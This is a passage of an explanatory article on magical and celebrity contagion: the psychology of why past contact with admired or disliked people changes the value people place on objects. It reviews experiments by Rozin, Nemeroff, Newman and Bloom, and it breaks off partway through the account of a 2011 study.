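# Magical contagion and celebrity contagion: how past contact changes the value of objects

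## The law of contagion and how object value is measured

Magical contagion is believing, or acting as if one believed, that contact passes some lasting quality of a person or thing to an object. The idea began in nineteenth-century anthropology and is now studied mainly in psychology, but also in consumer research and philosophy. Psychologists have used it to explain why people pay large sums for ordinary things worn or handled by someone they admire, and why they turn down clean, usable things worn or handled by someone they dislike.

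In April 1996 the auction house Sotheby's sold the estate of Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis, the widow of President John F. Kennedy, and an interior designer named Juan Pablo Molyneux paid $48,875 for her tape measure. Usborne (1996), in *Birth of a new legend as relics of Jackie O's Camelot*, described a rather grand object, a silver-cased piece from Tiffany with the initials JBK. Even so, Sotheby's high estimate was $700, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40-Carat Ring Is Auction’s Gem, Fetching $2.6 Million*. Another Tiffany tape of the same age would measure a room equally well, and one from a hardware shop would do it for a few dollars. What the buyer paid for was provenance, the record of where an object came from and who owned or used it. A valuation is history-dependent when it differs between two physically identical objects because their pasts differ. (The initials spoil the example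 slightly, but an engraver could cut the same letters into a twin, and buyers who knew that would not pay $48,875 for the twin.)

People at the sale gave different reasons for the prices. Molyneux called the tape measure a nice piece of history and expected to use it at work. Maureen O'Connor, a former mayor of San Diego, spent $11,500 on salt and pepper shakers as presents for her 13 siblings and spoke of growing up under "Camelot", the nickname for the Kennedy years. John Bloch, who ran Sotheby's jewelry department, thought buyers wanted something that Mrs. Onassis had worn and loved. His explanation is the closest of the three to contagion, but he was speaking as a seller.

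### From Frazer's magicians to American students

The idea that contact changes an object entered scholarship through the study of magic in traditional societies. *A General Theory of Magic* (Mauss and Hubert, 1902) credits the English anthropologist Edward Tylor as one of the first to write about "sympathetic magic", in which like produces like, contact results in contagion, and people treat a part as the whole. James Frazer's *The Golden Bough* (1890) gave the subject its standard form by reducing magical thought to two principles. Under the law of similarity, an effect resembles its cause, so a magician can bring something about by imitating it. Under the law of contagion, things that have touched "continue to act on each other at a distance" after they part.

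Someone who tries to harm an enemy by burning a doll that looks like him is relying on similarity, and the doll need never have been near him. Burning a lock of the enemy's hair relies on contagion instead, because the hair was once part of him, whether or not it resembles him.

Frazer thought that both laws came from one mistake. The mind links ideas that resemble each other or occur together, and the magician takes these links between thoughts for links between things. Frazer thus explained contagion by association, while later psychologists often treat contagion and association as rival explanations of why a dead president's chair is worth so much.

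Marcel Mauss and Henri Hubert, French sociologists of the next generation, objected to how Frazer used these laws. They argued that sympathy could not define magic because religion is full of it too. At the festival of Succoth, for example, the priest in the temple of Jerusalem poured water on the altar to bring rain. They still described the law of contagion broadly. In a passage that the blog Residua reprinted as *The Law of Contiguity* (2011), Mauss says that magical thought treats clothes, footprints, beds, chairs and everyday objects as parts of a person's body, and that the contact need not be permanent or frequent. A tape measure would count as one of these everyday objects.

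Psychologists usually summarize the law of contagion as "once in contact, always in contact" and credit the phrase to Mauss, although Frazer had already used nearly the same words to describe the magician's error. Frazer's magician acts on an object to affect the person it came from, whereas at an auction the influence is supposed to run from the person to the object and perhaps on to the buyer. Nemeroff and Rozin (2000), in *Imagining the Impossible*, call influence from the person forward contagion and the magician's kind backward contagion. They found weak signs of the backward kind as well. When they asked American undergraduates to imagine that a disliked person had got hold of their old hairbrush or a lock of their hair, about 30% felt some discomfort.

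Paul Rozin and Carol Nemeroff came to Frazer's work through research on disgust. *The laws of sympathetic magic* (Rozin and Nemeroff, 1990) describes how Rozin and April Fallon, while studying disgust at the University of Pennsylvania, noticed that a cockroach or a worm could make good food inedible to people there by touching it, even when it left no trace that anyone could see or taste. Their subjects also often refused a realistic fly made of candy, even though they knew it was candy. Frazer had described both reactions, the first as contagion and the second as similarity, and had thought of them as habits of "primitive" minds.

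Nemeroff and Rozin made two changes to turn this description into a hypothesis about educated Americans. They dropped Frazer's claim that humanity progresses from magic to religion to science, because they found all three in the same modern people. They also broadened "belief" to include everything from explicit doctrine to a vague "as if" feeling. The resulting prediction is that people who would deny any law of contagion will still act according to it.

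An experiment on similarity shows how such a test works. Undergraduates watched an experimenter pour sugar from a commercial box into two clean bottles, then chose which to label "sucrose" and which to label "sodium cyanide, poison". Many were reluctant to sip sugar water from the bottle labeled cyanide, although they admitted that the feeling was unfounded. Later participants were reluctant even when the label read "not sodium cyanide". The tests of contagion followed the same plan, using juice that a sterilized cockroach had touched and laundered clothes that a disliked person had worn.

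Because the hypothesis uses "belief" loosely, asking people whether they believe in contagion cannot refute it. The evidence has to come from what they choose and how they feel, but people may be reluctant to wear a shirt for reasons unrelated to any transferred quality.

### Essence, and four properties that psychologists claim for it

The source is the person or thing whose contact is supposed to change an object. The essence is the unseen quality that people seem to treat as passing from the source to the object, which anthropologists often called by the Melanesian word *mana*. Valence is whether people regard the source as good or bad. Positive contagion is contact that raises an object's value, as with an admired wearer, and negative contagion is contact that lowers it, as with a cockroach or a hated wearer. In principle, almost any quality can be treated as passing this way, including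 strength, growth rate, moral worth and bad intentions.

Psychologists also use the term "essence" when they study psychological essentialism, the belief that things have a hidden nature that makes them what they are. Someone who thinks a tiger dyed black is still a tiger because its inner nature hasn't changed is an essentialist about tigers. Belief in contagion also requires thinking that one thing's hidden nature can pass into another by touch, so a person could be an essentialist without believing in contagion. Nemeroff and Rozin treat the two beliefs as related. They compare the "soul-stuff" that some people seem to find in a worn sweater with the causal essence that other psychologists describe, and they suspect that children pick up both ideas without much direct teaching.

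Researchers usually claim that contagion needs physical contact, that a little contact is enough, that the effect lasts, and that bad sources have stronger effects than good ones. Much of the evidence for the first three claims comes from studies in the 1990s in which participants imagined wearing a sweater and rated how that would feel, from −100 (the worst feeling imaginable) to +100 (the best).

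- *Contact.* Participants gave much lower ratings to a sweater that a person with AIDS had worn for a day, and that someone had then washed, than to one that such a person had owned and never worn.
- *Small doses.* Five minutes of wear, followed by washing, still made the sweater significantly less desirable. Participants also felt as bad about a single live AIDS virus entering their body as about a million.
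- *Duration.* Asked about a sweater last worn between one day and one year earlier, 54% of participants gave ratings that did not change with time. Averaged over everyone, 92% of the one-day effect remained after a year.
- *Negativity.* Virtually all participants reacted to objects that a disliked or unsavoury person had touched. Only about a third reacted to objects that a friend, a lover or a hero had touched, even when they could name their own hero. Nemeroff and Rozin see a similar pattern in the Hindu caste system, where contact with a lower caste pollutes and contact with a higher one does next to nothing.

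The researchers chose AIDS because it mixes infection with moral stigma, but that mixture makes the results hard to interpret. A person who sensibly thinks one virus might be enough to infect will rate one virus as badly as a million without any magical thinking. Such caution is a weaker explanation for dread of a washed sweater that has been in a drawer for a year. The evidence on small doses and long duration comes from a frightening disease, so applying it to an admired owner's tape measure is conjecture. The negativity finding can be reconciled with the prices at Sotheby's because an auction needs only two determined bidders, even if most people do not care.

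### Ratings, stated prices and auction prices

The experiments measure an object's value in three main ways, and the choice affects the answer.

Rating scales measure how people would feel about wearing, touching or owning an object. They can capture aversion as well as attraction, which prices cannot easily do because few people would think to name a price below zero. But the answers have no consequences for respondents, and small changes of wording matter. In one study that Nemeroff and Rozin describe, people's sense of guilt predicted how *worried* they were about catching AIDS better than their knowledge and actual risk behaviour combined, but knowledge and behaviour were better predictors of how *likely* they thought they were to catch it. In another, people imagined catching flu from a lover, a stranger or an enemy. They expected the enemy's germs to make them sickest, but their estimates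 of the chance of infection did not differ significantly. Nemeroff and Rozin attribute this to a difference between "head" and "heart": emotional questions elicit magical thinking, while asking for a probability suppresses it. A study that uses only unemotional questions may therefore find less contagion.

Willingness to pay is the highest price a person says they would give, or does give, for an object. It is measured in money, so it can be compared across objects. But people who only state a price don't have to pay it, and the price may include a guess about resale value, so a person who feels nothing for a film star's sweater can still name a high figure. Some studies instead ask how willing someone would be to buy the object, which is another rating rather than a price.

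Researchers measure how much an owner adds to an object's value by comparing the price a buyer actually paid at auction with the auction house's estimate. The Kennedy sale suits this method because Sotheby's based many of its estimates on what the objects would be worth regardless of who had owned them, according to the Los Angeles Times.

| Object | Estimate (upper figure) | Price | Price ÷ estimate | Reported by |
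|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footstool from the White House | $150 | $33,350 | 222 | Usborne |
| Silver-cased tape measure | $700 | $48,875 | 70 | Los Angeles Times |
| Reproduction etching of Washington | $30 | $2,070 | 69 | Los Angeles Times |
| Kunzite and diamond ring | $8,000 | $415,000 | 52 | Los Angeles Times |
| Wicker baskets | $200 | $9,200 | 46 | Los Angeles Times |
| 40-carat engagement ring | $600,000 | $2.58 million | 4 | Los Angeles Times |

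The ratio can mislead. The engagement ring has the lowest ratio in the table, but its buyer paid almost $2 million over the estimate, far more than the buyer of any other object. The prices include Sotheby's commission, 15% on the first $50,000, so the winning bid for the tape measure was $42,500. The estimates were also low partly to stir up excitement, so it is safer to compare objects within one sale than across sales. Prices also reflect the keenest bidders, who may be very different from the average person.

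A high ratio also doesn't show that *contact* raised the price. The etching, which its owner would have looked at more than handled, sold for as much relative to its estimate as the tape measure did. To isolate the effect of contact, researchers have to test whether the objects the owner touched most sold for the most relative to their estimates. George Newman and Paul Bloom did this with three estate sales in *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions* (2014).

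### Main effects, interactions and eta squared

Most of the experiments vary two things at once, for instance who had the sweater and whether that person wore it. Suppose four equal groups each rate one sweater from −100 to +100, with these invented averages:

| | Wore it | Owned it, never wore it |
|---|---|---|
| Admired person | +40 | +20 |
| Hated person | −40 | −20 |

A main effect is the difference one factor makes, averaged over the levels of the other. Sweaters from the admired person average +30 and those from the hated person −30, so there is a large main effect of valence. Worn and unworn sweaters both average 0, so there is no main effect of contact, even though contact changed the rating in every row. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Here, contact raised the ratings of the admired person's sweaters and lowered those of the hated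 person's, which is the interaction the law of contagion predicts.

Eta squared (η²) measures how large an effect is. It is the share of all the variation in people's answers that goes with a given factor, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it:

η² = (variation that goes with the factor) ÷ (total variation)

Variation here means the sum of squared distances from the average. In the invented example, suppose that individuals within each group also differ, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the group's average) of 30 points. Per person, valence contributes 30² = 900, the interaction 10² = 100, and individual differences 30² = 900, for a total of 1,900. Eta squared is then about 0.47 for valence and 0.05 for the interaction. The interaction's share is small, but it is the only part of the result that concerns contact. Its share would grow if the two people were less extreme, because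 valence would then contribute less to the total. So an eta squared from one experiment does not apply directly to another, and it does not convert into dollars.

*Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, a plan by Chan, Jin and colleagues to repeat a 2011 study by Newman, Bloom and Gil Diesendruck, lists the original study's effect sizes. The owner's valence had an eta squared of 0.22 for how much participants valued a possession, and the owner's fame had one of 0.05. Fame had an eta squared of 0.61, very large for psychology, for how much participants thought other people would want the object. The interaction of fame and valence had an eta squared of 0.03 for the desire for physical contact, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.00 to 0.07. With a little over two hundred participants, an effect that small is hard to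 distinguish from no effect.

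## Objects touched by disgusting or disliked sources

In *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986) gave 50 American undergraduates a series of short tasks involving disgusting, dangerous or valued objects. Two of the tasks tested contagion, one with juice and one with shirts.

### The cockroach and the laundered shirt

In the juice task, participants tasted some juice and marked how much they liked it on a 200-millimeter line. The experimenter then dipped either a dead, sterilized cockroach or a plastic birthday candle in the juice, took it out and asked for a second rating. Participants heard beforehand that the cockroach was sterile and safe. According to the chart in *Core Disgust*, a page of an online psychology textbook, liking fell from about 120 to about 20 after the cockroach and stayed at about 120 after the candle.

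Ratings did not change after the candle was dipped in the drink, so neither dipping a foreign object in a drink nor asking the same question twice lowers liking by itself. Taking the cockroach out removes the sight of it and the chance of swallowing it, and sterilizing it removes the germs, which would otherwise be a good reason to refuse the drink.

Sterilizing is the weakest of these controls, because it works only if participants trust the experimenter completely, and they lose little by refusing. If someone thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the sterilizing failed, and would pay $500 to avoid the resulting illness, then avoiding the risk is worth 50 cents to them, which may be more than a few sips of juice are worth. This could explain why people refuse the juice, but it does not explain well why their liking for it drops by half the scale.

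The candle also does not control for association. The cockroach makes the juice remind people of cockroaches whether or not anything passes into it, and the candle doesn't. A cockroach placed next to the glass without touching it would have been a closer comparison. Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff pointed out that the two laws of magic match the two classical laws of association, contiguity and similarity, and they added an experiment on conditioned disgust to explore this parallel.

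In the other task, participants judged laundered shirts that a liked, a neutral or a disliked person had worn, and found the disliked person's shirt less desirable than the other two. Laundering removes sweat and smell. The neutral person's shirt controls for a general distaste for second-hand clothes, which would have made all three shirts equally less desirable. Hygiene could still explain the result if people assume that those they dislike are dirtier, as some probably do, and that the dirt survives washing.

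The same study also tested similarity. Participants liked a piece of fudge much less when it was shaped like dog feces (about 100) than when it was shaped like a disc (about 140). They were far less willing to hold rubber vomit between their lips than a rubber sink stopper, and they threw darts less accurately at photographs of people they liked. These reactions were to how things looked, since the fudge had never touched feces and the photographs had never touched the people in them. The juice, by contrast, looked the same before and after the cockroach touched it. Nemeroff and Rozin call contagion the opposite of similarity because a contaminated thing is not what it seems, and this can be known only from its history. Contagion, unlike similarity, is therefore a case of history-dependent valuation.

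Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff reported a great deal of evidence for magical thinking in all 50 participants. This result is weaker than it sounds because it pools many tasks. If one "magical" response is enough to count, and each of ten tasks has a 50% chance of producing one at random, only about one person in a thousand will show none. The average ratings for each task are better evidence.

### Infection, misfortune and moral taint

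In *Operation of the sympathetic magical law of contagion in interpersonal attitudes*, Rozin, Nemeroff and colleagues (1989) used a questionnaire to ask how contact with a friend, a lover, a disliked person or an unsavory person would change an object's value. The same object gained or lost value depending on the participant's relationship with whoever had touched it. Caution about germs cannot easily explain this result, since a lover's hairbrush is no cleaner than a disliked person's.

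A person may refuse a sweater because its last wearer was ill, because of what he did, because something terrible happened to him, or because he was a stranger. Rozin, Markwith and McCauley (1994) tried to separate these reasons in *Sensitivity to Indirect Contacts with Other Persons*. They asked college students and their parents to rate sweaters that unknown men had worn, beds the men had slept in and cars they had owned. The descriptions differed mainly in one fact about the man. In his lecture slides *Disgust*, Rozin (2010) reported how far the ratings of 453 to 507 students fell below those for a new sweater or car, on a scale from 0 to 100.

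| Previous wearer or owner | Reason for aversion | Sweater | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy man | Unfamiliarity | −20 | −10 |
| Man maimed in a car accident | Misfortune | −33 | −28 |
| Convicted murderer | Moral taint | −57 | −48 |
| Man with tuberculosis | Infection | −61 | −44 |
| Man with AIDS | All of the above | −60 | −52 |

All of these men are strangers, so subtracting the first row from the others shows what each description adds. For the sweater, the accident adds 13 points, the murder conviction 37 and tuberculosis 41. The accident victim did nothing wrong and has no infectious disease, yet people wanted his sweater less than a healthy man's. The murderer has no infectious disease either, and his sweater was almost as unwelcome as one from a man with tuberculosis. Fear of infection therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though it may account for part of the tuberculosis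 row.

If some of the aversion is ordinary fear of germs, it should be weaker for a car than for something worn next to the skin. The penalty for tuberculosis does shrink from 61 to 44 for cars, while the penalty for a murderer shrinks only from 57 to 48. But the penalty for AIDS shrinks no more than the murderer's, so the results at best suggest that fear of germs plays a part.

The chart in *Interpersonal Disgust*, another page of the same textbook, adds more conditions. The healthy man's sweater averaged 72 and that of a gay man without AIDS 45, so for these raters in the early 1990s, being gay lowered the rating more than losing a leg did (58). If the man had AIDS, the rating was almost the same whether he got it from a transfusion (29) or was gay (26). Moral taint evidently depends on the rater's morals, and the ratings would probably differ today.

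Rozin, Markwith and McCauley concluded that aversion to AIDS combines all four reasons. The reasons can't simply add up, because in the table they would total 111 points on a 100-point scale. People who were sensitive to one source of aversion also tended to be sensitive to the others, but the correlations were in the .30s, so any two of the sensitivities share only about 9% to 15% of their variation. Noisy ratings would lower that figure somewhat, but the four reasons still look more separate than they would if moral and physical shortcomings had the common negative core that Nemeroff and Rozin see behind them.

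These ratings also bear on the claim that bad contact matters more than good. Nemeroff and Rozin suspect an evolutionary reason for this bias, since few things are as good as a fatal illness is bad. Part of the gap may also come from the measuring scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, a new sweater scored 92 and a healthy stranger's scored 72, so a hero's sweater could score at most 28 points above the stranger's and 8 above the new one, while a murderer's could score up to 72 points below the stranger's. The bias probably does not disappear on a scale from −100 to +100, which the same researchers used elsewhere and which leaves room on both sides. But comparing used things with new ones on a scale that ends just above the rating for "new" would make negative contagion look stronger even if the two kinds were equal.

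### One's own things in other people's hands

In these studies, backward contagion, the kind used in magic, appears as feelings about who now has one's old things. In the 1989 questionnaire, 30% of undergraduates were uneasy about a disliked person having their hairbrush or hair, while about 37% felt some pleasure at a friend or lover having it. These figures therefore do not show the negativity bias. But lovers have long exchanged locks of hair, and a person can enjoy that without any magical belief.

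Rozin, Dunn and Fedotova (2018), in *Reversing the causal arrow*, studied negative contagion in 206 American adults recruited online. Each participant read 20 short scenarios in which a convicted rapist or a personal enemy ended up with the participant's blood, hair, signature, photocopied signature or travel diary. They rated each scenario from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 100 (very comfortable), with 50 as neutral. The average rating was below 50 for 188 participants (91%), which the researchers count as negative backward contagion.

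That is a generous way of counting, because it treats any discomfort as contagion. The separate results fit Frazer's law poorly:

- Participants were about 21 points less comfortable, on average, when the recipient knew their name. If a person's essence is in their hair, it is there whoever knows about it.
- They were about 23 points *more* comfortable when the recipient burned the signature than when he kept it. Frazer's magician burns the hair in order to hurt its owner.
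- The photocopy bothered them as much as the original. When a rapist kept it, comfort averaged 14 for the copy and 16 for the original, although the participant's hand had never touched the copy.

The researchers ran a second study to check the problem with burning. They asked 177 adults to imagine that a stranger, a convicted murderer or a personal enemy had found their fingernail clippings, a vial of their blood, their signature, their travel journal, their photo album or their old shirt. The finder did one of six things with the item without ever knowing whose it was.

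| What the finder does | Average comfort (50 = neutral) |
|---|---|
| Displays it on a shelf | 25.3 |
| Stores it in an attic | 31.1 |
| Gives it away | 34.0 |
| Loses track of it | 38.4 |
| Throws it in a septic tank | 41.3 |
| Burns it | 48.8 |

Burning again brought people back to neutral. The researchers concluded that possession matters more than harm to the object, and that it matters little who the possessor is. But comfort averaged 41.7 for the stranger, 35.5 for the murderer and 32.6 for the enemy, a difference that missed their strict significance threshold (p = .048 against .01). With about 60 people for each recipient, missing that threshold is weak evidence that the recipient makes no difference.

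Participants may just have been afraid of what the recipient would do to them. Rozin, Dunn and Fedotova considered blackmail and planted evidence, but thought such fears could be only a partial explanation. They argued that a stranger has no motive to harm anyone, and that it should make no difference whether the rapist knows the person's name. Neither argument is convincing. A rapist who knows the name can look the person up, and a stranger who displays someone's fingernail clippings on a shelf may seem threatening. Burning the object also removes nearly every practical risk. Practical fear is a weaker explanation for the discomfort when the finder merely loses the object, though somebody else might pick it up.

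The shirt, the closest match to the sweaters in the earlier studies, averaged 47, which was not significantly different from neutral. The photo album scored worst of the six at 30, just below the blood. This looks at least as much like a concern for privacy as a belief that a person's essence travels with their things. The study does show that most people care where their personal things end up, but that is a preference about an object's future rather than its past, and it is much less clear whether it is contagion. The researchers suggest that people feel uneasy when part of their "extended self", including things they own or have made, is out in the world.

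The photocopy is also a problem for forward contagion, which is usually defined as requiring physical contact. *Contamination without contact* refers to several experiments in which people reacted as if contagion had occurred even though there was no contact. In one, by Kim and Kim, people avoided things that had only been near a murderer.

### Small doses and long delays

Psychologists claim that a little contact has about as much effect as a lot, a property they call dose insensitivity. The cockroach experiment is often cited as evidence, but it used only one dose, so it shows that a brief dip is enough to have an effect, not that a longer dip would have no more. Nemeroff and Rozin also report that people were reluctant to drink juice containing a thousandth of a lethal dose of cyanide, a harmless amount common in everyday foods, but this too involved only one dose. Researchers have to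 vary the dose to test for insensitivity. The clearest case is the comparison of one AIDS virus with a million, but ordinary caution can also explain that result.

Nemeroff and Rozin also claim "route insensitivity", meaning that contact with any part of the source can transmit contagion. They report that 43% of participants could not name a single place on the body of a person with AIDS that they would feel comfortable touching, while the other 57% could. People were similarly divided on permanence, with 54% giving sweater ratings that did not change with time and almost half giving ratings that did. For *Magical contagion and AIDS risk perception in a college population* (1994), Nemeroff and her colleagues surveyed 399 students on permanence, dose and backward effects. The students knew a lot about AIDS, and only "a significant subset" of them showed the magical pattern. Calling these properties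 common therefore seems more accurate than calling them laws.

Everyday behavior is hard to reconcile with a strict version of either claim. Strangers have handled every banknote and doorknob, yet most people use both without a thought. Jewish dietary law explicitly allows for small doses, so kosher food stays kosher if a non-kosher substance falls in by accident and makes up less than one-sixtieth of the volume. Nemeroff and Rozin answer that rituals limit contagion and that most people don't attend to the history of what they touch. This is plausible, since being told who last held a doorknob can change how people feel about touching it. But it makes the claims hard to refute, because any missing reaction can be explained as inattention unless researchers measure attention separately.

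The best evidence here for a lasting effect on real behavior comes from research on shopping. Scientific American's *Retail Products May Suffer Guilt By Association* describes an experiment in which participants who saw a package of cookies touching a box of sanitary napkins were less likely to accept a cookie, even an hour later. An hour is a short delay, but the participants were turning down real cookies.

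### What participants said, and who they were

Participants did not usually claim that the objects were dangerous. *Head versus heart* (Rozin, Grant and colleagues, 2007) reports that people often laughed at themselves or nearly apologized when they admitted they didn't want to drink apple juice from a brand-new bedpan or wear a heat-sterilized sweater that someone with AIDS had worn. According to Nemeroff and Rozin, they often called their feelings "irrational" but still did not want the juice. When the researchers asked them to back the feeling with money, most would not.

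The researchers take this as evidence of a conflict between what people know and what they feel. Politeness could also explain part of it. A student who doubts the experimenter's claim that the cockroach is sterile may find it easier to say "I know this is silly" than to accuse the experimenter of lying.

Participants may exaggerate their reactions to please the experimenter, and the purpose of dipping a cockroach in someone's juice is easy to guess. Nemeroff and Rozin avoided this problem in a 1989 study of the idea that "you are what you eat". Students read about an invented people who hunted turtles and wild boar. In one version the people ate the boar and hunted turtles only for their shells, and in the other they ate the turtles and hunted boar only for their tusks. Asked to describe a typical member, students who had read about boar eaters chose more boar-like traits, such as being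 aggressive or a good runner. Nothing in the task pointed to the hypothesis, so pleasing the experimenter is an unlikely explanation. The effects were also small, which suggests that the large effects in more transparent experiments may be partly due to participants guessing the purpose.

The early samples were small and narrow. Even if an effect appears in all 50 people in a sample, as many as about 6% of the population could be exceptions, and the population represented here is only American undergraduates. The 1994 sweater study added parents, and the 2018 participants were adults with an average age in the mid-thirties, but they were still Americans and mostly white. In the 2018 studies, backward contagion was unrelated to gender, religiosity or politics. Religious people were therefore not producing the effect on their own, but this doesn't show whether it occurs in other countries.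 The more serious limitation is that, while the juice was real, the sweaters of people with AIDS, the hairbrushes given away and the fingernails on the shelf were imaginary, and people don't always know what they would do with a murderer's sweater.

There seems to be no preregistered replication of the 1986 experiments, that is, a repeat with predictions and analysis fixed in advance. Chan and colleagues planned a replication, but of the later work on celebrities. The nearest substitutes are new studies of the same ideas by the original researchers and their collaborators. The 2018 work found far more backward contagion than the 30% of 1989, but it included a rapist among the recipients and counted differently, so the two figures are not comparable. The cookie experiment applied the idea behind the cockroach and juice experiment to supermarket goods, and measured an outcome that required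 people to act. The reluctance also affects public utilities. *Psychological aspects of the rejection of recycled water* argues that where cost and engineering are manageable, the main obstacle to drinking treated wastewater is now largely psychological.

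## Why people pay for celebrity possessions: contact, association and resale

A jersey that the baseball player Babe Ruth wore in the 1932 World Series sold for $24.1 million in 2024, according to Chambers (2025) in *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?* Positive contagion could explain that price, but contagion does not as easily explain what people pay for the belongings of hated people. Chan and colleagues mention that the possessions of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" who killed people with mail bombs, brought in about $190,000, and that one of Hitler's Mercedes cars sold for around $7 million. If contact with an evil person spoils an object, the Mercedes should have sold for less than a similar car with an ordinary past.

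Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011), in *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, ran three online experiments to test contagion, association and market demand as explanations for both kinds of purchase. They concluded that market demand plays a role but that contagion is the critical factor.

### What each explanation predicts

Under the association account, an object gains or loses value because it brings its source to mind. A fan pays for a singer's sweater for the same reason he might buy a signed photograph, and no part of the singer needs to have passed into the wool. Newman and colleagues reasoned that people do not want reminders of someone they despise, so a despised person's things should be worth nothing to them, and anyone who buys such things must admire the owner. That reasoning is doubtful, because people can value a reminder for being interesting rather than pleasant.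 A museum might want a dictator's car because of what he did.

Under the market-demand account, people value an object because they expect other people to pay for it. The price then depends on how many people have heard of the owner, not on whether the owner was a good person, which would explain why Hitler's car is valuable. Chan and colleagues add that scarcity raises prices, but scarcity can't be enough, because an accountant's old sweater is as scarce as a film star's.

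Under contagion, physical contact matters, and the owner's valence determines whether it helps or hurts.

| Explanation | Admired owner | Despised owner | What should change the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Higher | None, or lower | How strongly the object recalls the owner |
| Market demand | Higher if famous | Higher if famous | The chance of reselling it |
| Contagion | Higher with more contact | Lower with more contact | How much the owner touched it |

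The most distinctive prediction of contagion is that the effect of contact on an object's value depends on whether people like or dislike the celebrity. Association can lead to the same prediction, though, if a much-worn sweater reminds people of the celebrity more strongly than one that stayed in its box.

Newman and colleagues also objected that the market explanation is circular, because it amounts to saying that people pay more because people pay more. Lachlan Deer disagreed in a *Referee Report* for Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews study plans before researchers collect data. Deer, who was reviewing Chan and colleagues' plan to repeat the 2011 experiments, argued that beliefs about what others will pay are a normal part of valuation, especially for collectibles and luxury goods, and need no first cause. He considered the explanation shallow rather than illogical, since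 it predicts prices without explaining where the demand began. Chan and colleagues accepted this and dropped the word "circular", according to Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Reply to PCIRR S1 RNR2 decision letter reviews*.

Deer seems right about the logic. Suppose a dealer pays $4,000 for a singer's sweater because she expects to sell it for $5,000 to a collector, who wants it because the singer wore it. Resale fully explains the dealer's price, but without the collector she would pay no more than for any other used sweater. So a high price does not show that most people in a market care about contact, because a few people who do care can raise what everyone else is willing to pay. The original demand also does not have to come from contagion. Stamp collectors, for example, pay large sums for printing errors, presumably without believing that a misprint has an essence.

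### Fame and character

In their first experiment, Newman and colleagues recruited 245 people through an online database at Yale University and analyzed the answers of 217. The participants' average age was 35, and two-thirds were women. Each of them named living people of one kind. Depending on the group, these had to be celebrities or personal acquaintances, and had to be "incredibly moral", "incredibly immoral", or moral at some times and immoral at others. That makes six groups, with two levels of fame and three of valence. Participants then imagined owning a sweater, a wristwatch or a pair of gloves that had belonged to such a person, and answered questions on scales from 1 to 9:

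- *Value.* How much would they like to own the item, how likely would they be to buy it, and is it worth keeping?
- *Desire for physical contact.* How much would they want to hug the person or shake their hand, and how much would they like to hold the item?
- *Expected market demand.* Would some people pay money for the item, and would others be impressed to learn that the participant owned it?

They also rated how much they liked the person and whether the item had historical value.

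The 2011 paper gave no effect sizes, so Chan and colleagues calculated eta squared from the F statistics in it. An F statistic compares how much the group averages differ with how much people within a group differ. It is around 1 when a factor makes no difference, and a large value is hard to put down to chance. The numbers in brackets after F, called degrees of freedom, are the number of groups compared minus one, and the number of participants minus the number of groups. For the effect of valence on the desire for contact, F(2, 211) = 66.55, and

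η² = (66.55 × 2) ÷ (66.55 × 2 + 211) = 0.39

(Chan and colleagues print 1 instead of 2. This must be a slip, since three levels of valence give 2 degrees of freedom and only 2 produces their 0.39.) Strictly, this is *partial* eta squared, which leaves the variation due to the other factor out of the total. It is therefore slightly larger than the share of all variation, here by about 0.01.

| What participants rated | Effect of fame (η²) | Effect of valence (η²) | Interaction (η²) |
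|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the item | 0.05 | 0.22 | None found |
| Desire for physical contact | None found | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Expected market demand | 0.61 | None found | 0.05 |

Fame strongly affected whether participants thought other people would pay for an item, F(1, 211) = 328.06, but had no detectable effect on whether they wanted contact themselves. Valence showed the reverse pattern. The value ratings were closer to the results for contact, with valence mattering about four times as much as fame. Fame should have mattered more than valence if participants had valued the items mainly for resale. It still had a small effect on value, so market demand may have played some part.

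The case against association is much weaker. Reminders of good people are pleasant and reminders of bad people aren't, so valence would also affect value if association were the cause. Newman and colleagues used liking for the owner as their measure of association and concluded that associations "do not appear to play a significant role". But in Chan and colleagues' summary of the 2011 findings, liking was higher for celebrities than for acquaintances and higher for moral people than for immoral ones, with no interaction between the two. Value followed the same pattern, and liking matched it more closely than the desire for contact did, because the desire for contact did not depend on fame overall. The 2011 paper showed the liking ratings only in a graph, without test statistics, so it is hard to say how close the match is. Newman and colleagues also used a mediation analysis to test whether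 the desire for contact statistically accounted for the link between the type of owner and the value of the item. Chan and colleagues describe the effects in that analysis as weak or absent, and left it out of their plan.

The wording of the questions also favors the contagion explanation. "How much would you like to hold this item in your hands?" is so close to "How much would you like to own this item?" that the answers would move together under any explanation. The other contact question is about hugging the person or shaking their hand, and people want to hug those they like. Asking whether "some people" would pay for an item is close to asking whether its owner is famous. The separation between contact and market demand in the table may therefore partly reflect the difference between how much people want an item and how famous its owner is.

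One smaller result looks like contagion but is fragile. Participants wanted more contact with moral celebrities than with moral acquaintances, but less contact with immoral or mixed celebrities than with similar acquaintances. An interaction this large (F(2, 211) = 3.12) would appear by chance about 4.6% of the time if there were no real one, just under the usual 5% limit. According to Chan and colleagues, Newman and colleagues had dropped 28 of the 245 participants without defining a cutoff. Those exclusions could hardly have produced an F of 66 or 328, but keeping or dropping a few participants could easily have moved this result past 5%.

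The value ratings also aren't prices. People may want to keep a good friend's wristwatch as much as a good actor's, which could be why fame had such a small effect on the ratings, but hardly anyone would bid thousands of dollars for the friend's. The experiment is therefore better evidence about why people want certain objects than about why some become expensive.

### Raising and lowering contact and resale

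For the second experiment, Newman and colleagues kept the object and owner the same and changed what participants knew about them. They asked 455 people, with an average age of 34, to name either their favorite living celebrity or a living public figure they considered evil, such as a mass murderer or a fanatical leader. Participants imagined finding that person's sweater on eBay and rated how willing they would be to buy it, compared with an identical used sweater from someone else. A rating of 1 meant much less likely to buy it and 9 much more likely. They also rated how pleasant it would be to wear. They then read one of four statements and answered both questions again:

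- *More contact.* The sweater was a gift, became one of the celebrity's favorites, and the celebrity wore it often.
- *Less contact.* The sweater was a gift, and the celebrity never wore it or even opened the box.
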